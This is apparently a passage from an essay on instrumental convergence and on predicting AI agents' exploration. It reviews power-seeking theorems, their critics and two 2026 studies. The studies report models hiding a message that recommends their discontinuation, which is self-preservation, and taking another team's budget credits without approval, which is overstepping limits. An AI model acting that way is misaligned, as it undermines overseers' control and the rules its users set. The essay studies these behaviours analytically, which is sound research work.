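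We can predict the courier's behaviour from the roads because we know its goal. In *Environmental Structure Can Cause Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner argues that an environment can support predictions even about agents whose goals nobody knows, because seeking power is often the best course for most of the goals an agent might have.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the mathematics behind this. It uses Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is one that collects as much reward as possible.

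A simple example is a robot that can either let its owner switch it off for good or enter a corridor and choose one of two rooms to stay in forever. It aims only to maximise its average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters. Swapping the rewards for being off and for the first room turns any reward function that makes being off best into one that makes the first room best. Every reward function that favours being off therefore has a partner that favours staying on, and the reward functions that favour the second room also favour staying on. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three endings in six ways. Being off is best in two of them, and one of the rooms is best in the other four. With 1,000 rooms, being off would be best in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

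Turner and colleagues use "most" goals to mean a majority of all the rearrangements of a reward function. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, and the corridor, where the robot can pick the better of two rooms, has a power of 2/3.

They apply the theorem to the game *Pac-Man*. In one position, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of other endings by going elsewhere. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward will not go left, although few of those functions resemble the game's own score. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most goals, so the result depends on how the states connect.

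None of this shows that exploration is useful to an agent. An optimal policy is optimal for the environment as it really is, so the robot acts as if it already knew where every door leads and had nothing to find out. Turner and colleagues leave partly observable environments to future work. If we tried to extend their theorem by treating what the agent has seen as part of its state, swapping rewards between such states would produce goals like "be mistaken about the second road", which are not the kind of goal a courier has. Tarsney's argument from Good's theorem does cover information gathering, because in his framework a goal ranks only the final outcomes.

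Turner has also described an environment that removes an AI's reason to seek power over people. Someone gives the AI a utility function and puts it in one half of the universe, with the humans in the other. After that, neither half can affect the other, so what happens to the humans adds the same amount to the AI's utility whatever the AI does. If the AI chooses actions for their effects, it has no reason to attack or control people, even if they would hate its goal.

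If the barrier had a one-way window, the AI could see the human side but still couldn't affect anyone there. It might have an excellent reason to watch, since a physics textbook would be as useful in its half as in ours. An environment can therefore give an AI a strong reason to explore without giving it any reason to take control.

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026), Turner argues that the environment alone never determines an AI's instrumental behaviour, which also depends on how the AI makes decisions. He imagines standing in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. The layout prevents him from eating both within the next minute, but it doesn't determine which he will choose.

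He also distinguishes the claim that most goals favour an action from the claim that most successful plans for a hard goal include it. The second claim fits exploration well. Nearly every plan that gets the blood samples delivered includes finding the laboratory, and nearly every winning plan in ARC-AGI-3 includes trying the keys. An observer can see this from the task alone, without a theory of what most agents want, but would need to know more to predict whether a particular agent will come up with such a plan and carry it out.

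### What the theorems leave undecided

An observer who doesn't know agents' goals could predict their choices with a ranking of situations if an agent were usually more likely to choose the higher-ranked of any two. Tarsney proves that no ranking works for every pair. His example can be restated with four unmarked doors, each leading to a different outcome, and two guards, only one of whom the agent can ask for help. The first guard locks the door to whichever outcome the agent names, which leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The second guard points to the door for the outcome the agent names, but he is right only half the time, so each of the other outcomes has a 1/6 chance.

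| Chance of an outcome the agent likes | With the guard who locks a door | With the guard who points to a door |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes every outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please should ask for the lock, while one that is hard to please should ask for the tip. An observer can't tell from the doors and guards which kind of agent is more common. Both kinds want help, but without knowing an agent's goal, the observer can't predict whether it will look for what to avoid or what to aim at.

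Tarsney thinks this limit matters less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would find that chance tempting, unless they already expected something very good or would have to give up a great deal to get such power. He thinks we may be able to predict relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world of many strong competitors.

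In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom, in his definition, infers what agents will pursue from what would be useful for them to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. The courier's map is a simple example. The map would help whatever its price, but it is worth buying only for less than 2.

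Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and asks which choices it is more likely to make than chance would suggest. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but none towards survival, cognitive enhancement or resources. Some of his results depend on which decision the agent faces, and he says he knows a natural way to spread probabilities over all possible desires but not over all possible decisions. This is a good reason to describe an agent's situation in detail before predicting its behaviour.

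David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about the agents people will build from theorems about random or rearranged goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who use judgment when they choose what to reward. Thorstad (2026) develops the objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He supposes that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

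Thorstad also imagines replacing the off switch with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. There it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. A defender might reply that a sophisticated agent would treat the sheep-counting states as one because they are so alike. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument about the off switch relied on that number.

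Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner's more recent position allows for a narrower conjecture, that training an AI hard for success will by default produce one that selects dangerous plans, largely because so many successful plans are dangerous. This meets Thorstad's demand for a claim about how agents come to be, but it needs evidence from training, which the theorems don't provide.

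These criticisms are weaker against predictions about exploration. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Predicting that a robot will look for the laboratory requires a much weaker claim, and we don't have to count possible goals if we know which task the robot is pursuing. But his point that agents have several goals still applies. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but that he still wouldn't rob a bank. A robot might have a good reason to look behind a door marked "staff only" but leave it shut because it also cares about following rules.

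### Two studies of instrumental behaviour

In 2026, two groups of researchers tested how far language models respond to incentives in their environment. Both measured how often models broke rules or acted against their users' wishes, and which changes to the situation made this more common, but neither measured exploration.

The larger study, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It covers 628,653 runs of 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one workplace, the model decides which messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the model. The researchers count hiding that message as unsanctioned behaviour.

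They varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing its own ends:

- whether the model had a stated goal
- whether its goal conflicted with those of the humans
- whether it was under threat
- whether anyone would review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether its reasoning was private

The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the amount of irrelevant material and the date.

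The researchers then compared how well each group of factors predicted the behaviour. If A is the improvement in fit from the strategic factors alone, B the improvement from the others alone and C the improvement from all 12, the strategic share is

(A − B + C) / 2C

When the two groups' contributions simply add together, this equals A/C. The strategic share was slightly above one half overall, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with conclusive data. It did not clearly rise or fall with capability. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, cautions that the split is somewhat arbitrary, because a different choice of factors might have changed it.

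Giving a model a goal, or putting that goal in conflict with the humans', multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. But whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference. The chance of success should strongly affect what an agent does if it acts for the sake of results, just as the usefulness of an answer should affect whether an agent explores for instrumental reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. However, they often conveyed this factor more subtly than the others, and they don't know whether the models detected it.

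In one workplace scenario, a user asked for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counted as unsanctioned. When the scenario included a conflict of goals, the Claude 4.5 models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. Asking for clarification is a way of gathering information, and the researchers think it may have a benign explanation, but the scoring did not distinguish it from other reasons for not sending the email.

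In *Instrumental Choices* (May 2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko used more ordinary tasks. They gave ten models seven jobs at a Linux command line, each in eight versions, and ran every combination three times. Each job has an approved procedure and a shortcut that, in most versions, breaks the rules. In one job, a cloud service is about to exceed its budget. The agent may scale services and request an extension, but it may not take credits from another team without approval from finance.

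The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The rate depended heavily on the version of the job.

| Change to the job | Effect on the shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The approved procedure no longer works | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules about the shortcut become vague | +4.8 |
| A permitted shortcut stops being useful | −7.6 |

Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This makes sense if they were responding to how much a shortcut could help. While the approved procedure worked, they completed 98.9% of the jobs, so a shortcut could hardly improve their chances, however high the stakes were.

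However, the environment was a poor predictor of what individual models did. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. In the budget job with the approved procedure blocked, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 had the same instrumental reason to take another team's credits. GLM-5.1 took them, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

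The agents in this experiment had to explore files, logs and tools to learn the approved procedure. They evidently found it, because they used it to succeed in 95.7% of the runs in which it was available. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues scored what the agents did to finish the job, not how much they investigated or whether they read more than they needed.

### A procedure for predicting exploration

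An observer who knows an agent's task can predict much of its exploration by working through five questions:

1. What must the agent know to succeed? Only facts that could change its best action count.
2. What does it already know, or believe firmly enough not to check?
3. What would it give up to find out, and could the attempt do lasting damage?
4. Will it remember the answer, and for how long will the answer be useful?
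5. Can it recognise that the information is valuable, especially if it already has a workable plan?

A curiosity score will add little to the prediction if the first four answers give a strong reason to explore or not to explore, provided that the agent can recognise that reason. If the reasons for and against exploring nearly balance, the prediction may depend on the score.

Suppose a company deploys a command-line agent to do the budget job from *Instrumental Choices*. The agent needs to know how large the shortfall is, which services it can safely scale down and how to request an extension. Its training taught it a lot about cloud services but nothing about this company's rules. Reading the budget file and the written procedure takes a few commands and can't break anything.

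Suppose success is worth 100 points and each look at a set of files subtracts 1. If the agent would succeed 70% of the time without reading the procedure and 95% of the time after reading it, reading raises its expected score by 25 points, or 24 after subtracting the effort. The observer should therefore expect almost any competent model to read it, including one that scores zero on a curiosity test.

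Knowing the other teams' budgets, by contrast, would not change what the agent does while the approved procedure works, so an agent with b below 1 should leave them alone. If the company then refuses the extension, the job will fail unless the agent finds credits that finance is willing to transfer. If there is a 40% chance that another team has such credits, looking for them is now worth 40. We can therefore predict that agents will seldom open the other teams' records before the refusal and will often open them afterwards. A researcher could check this in the command logs, and the prediction would be wrong if agents opened the records equally often before and after.

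Memory and horizon affect how much the agent should learn. An agent that does the job once has no reason to study how finance makes decisions. If it does the job every month and keeps notes, a thorough study in the first month could help it for years. Without notes, it would have to read the same procedure every month, and someone who didn't know it forgets might see this as unusual diligence.

The fifth question is the hardest to answer from a description of the workplace. Someone may have left a note about spare credits in a folder the agent has no reason to open, or in a list of files it reads for another purpose. The agents that passed over planted solutions show that a model can see something useful and carry on with its own plan, so the observer would need to test this particular model with such a note.

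The procedure also doesn't predict what the agent will do with what it learns. After the refusal, both GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 would have a reason to find out which team has spare credits, but judging by their records, only GLM-5.1 might take them without asking. To predict that, the observer needs to know how the model treats rules that keep it from succeeding.

The agent may look at the other teams' budgets early because it expects the company to refuse the extension and is preparing for that, so doing so doesn't prove that it is curious either.
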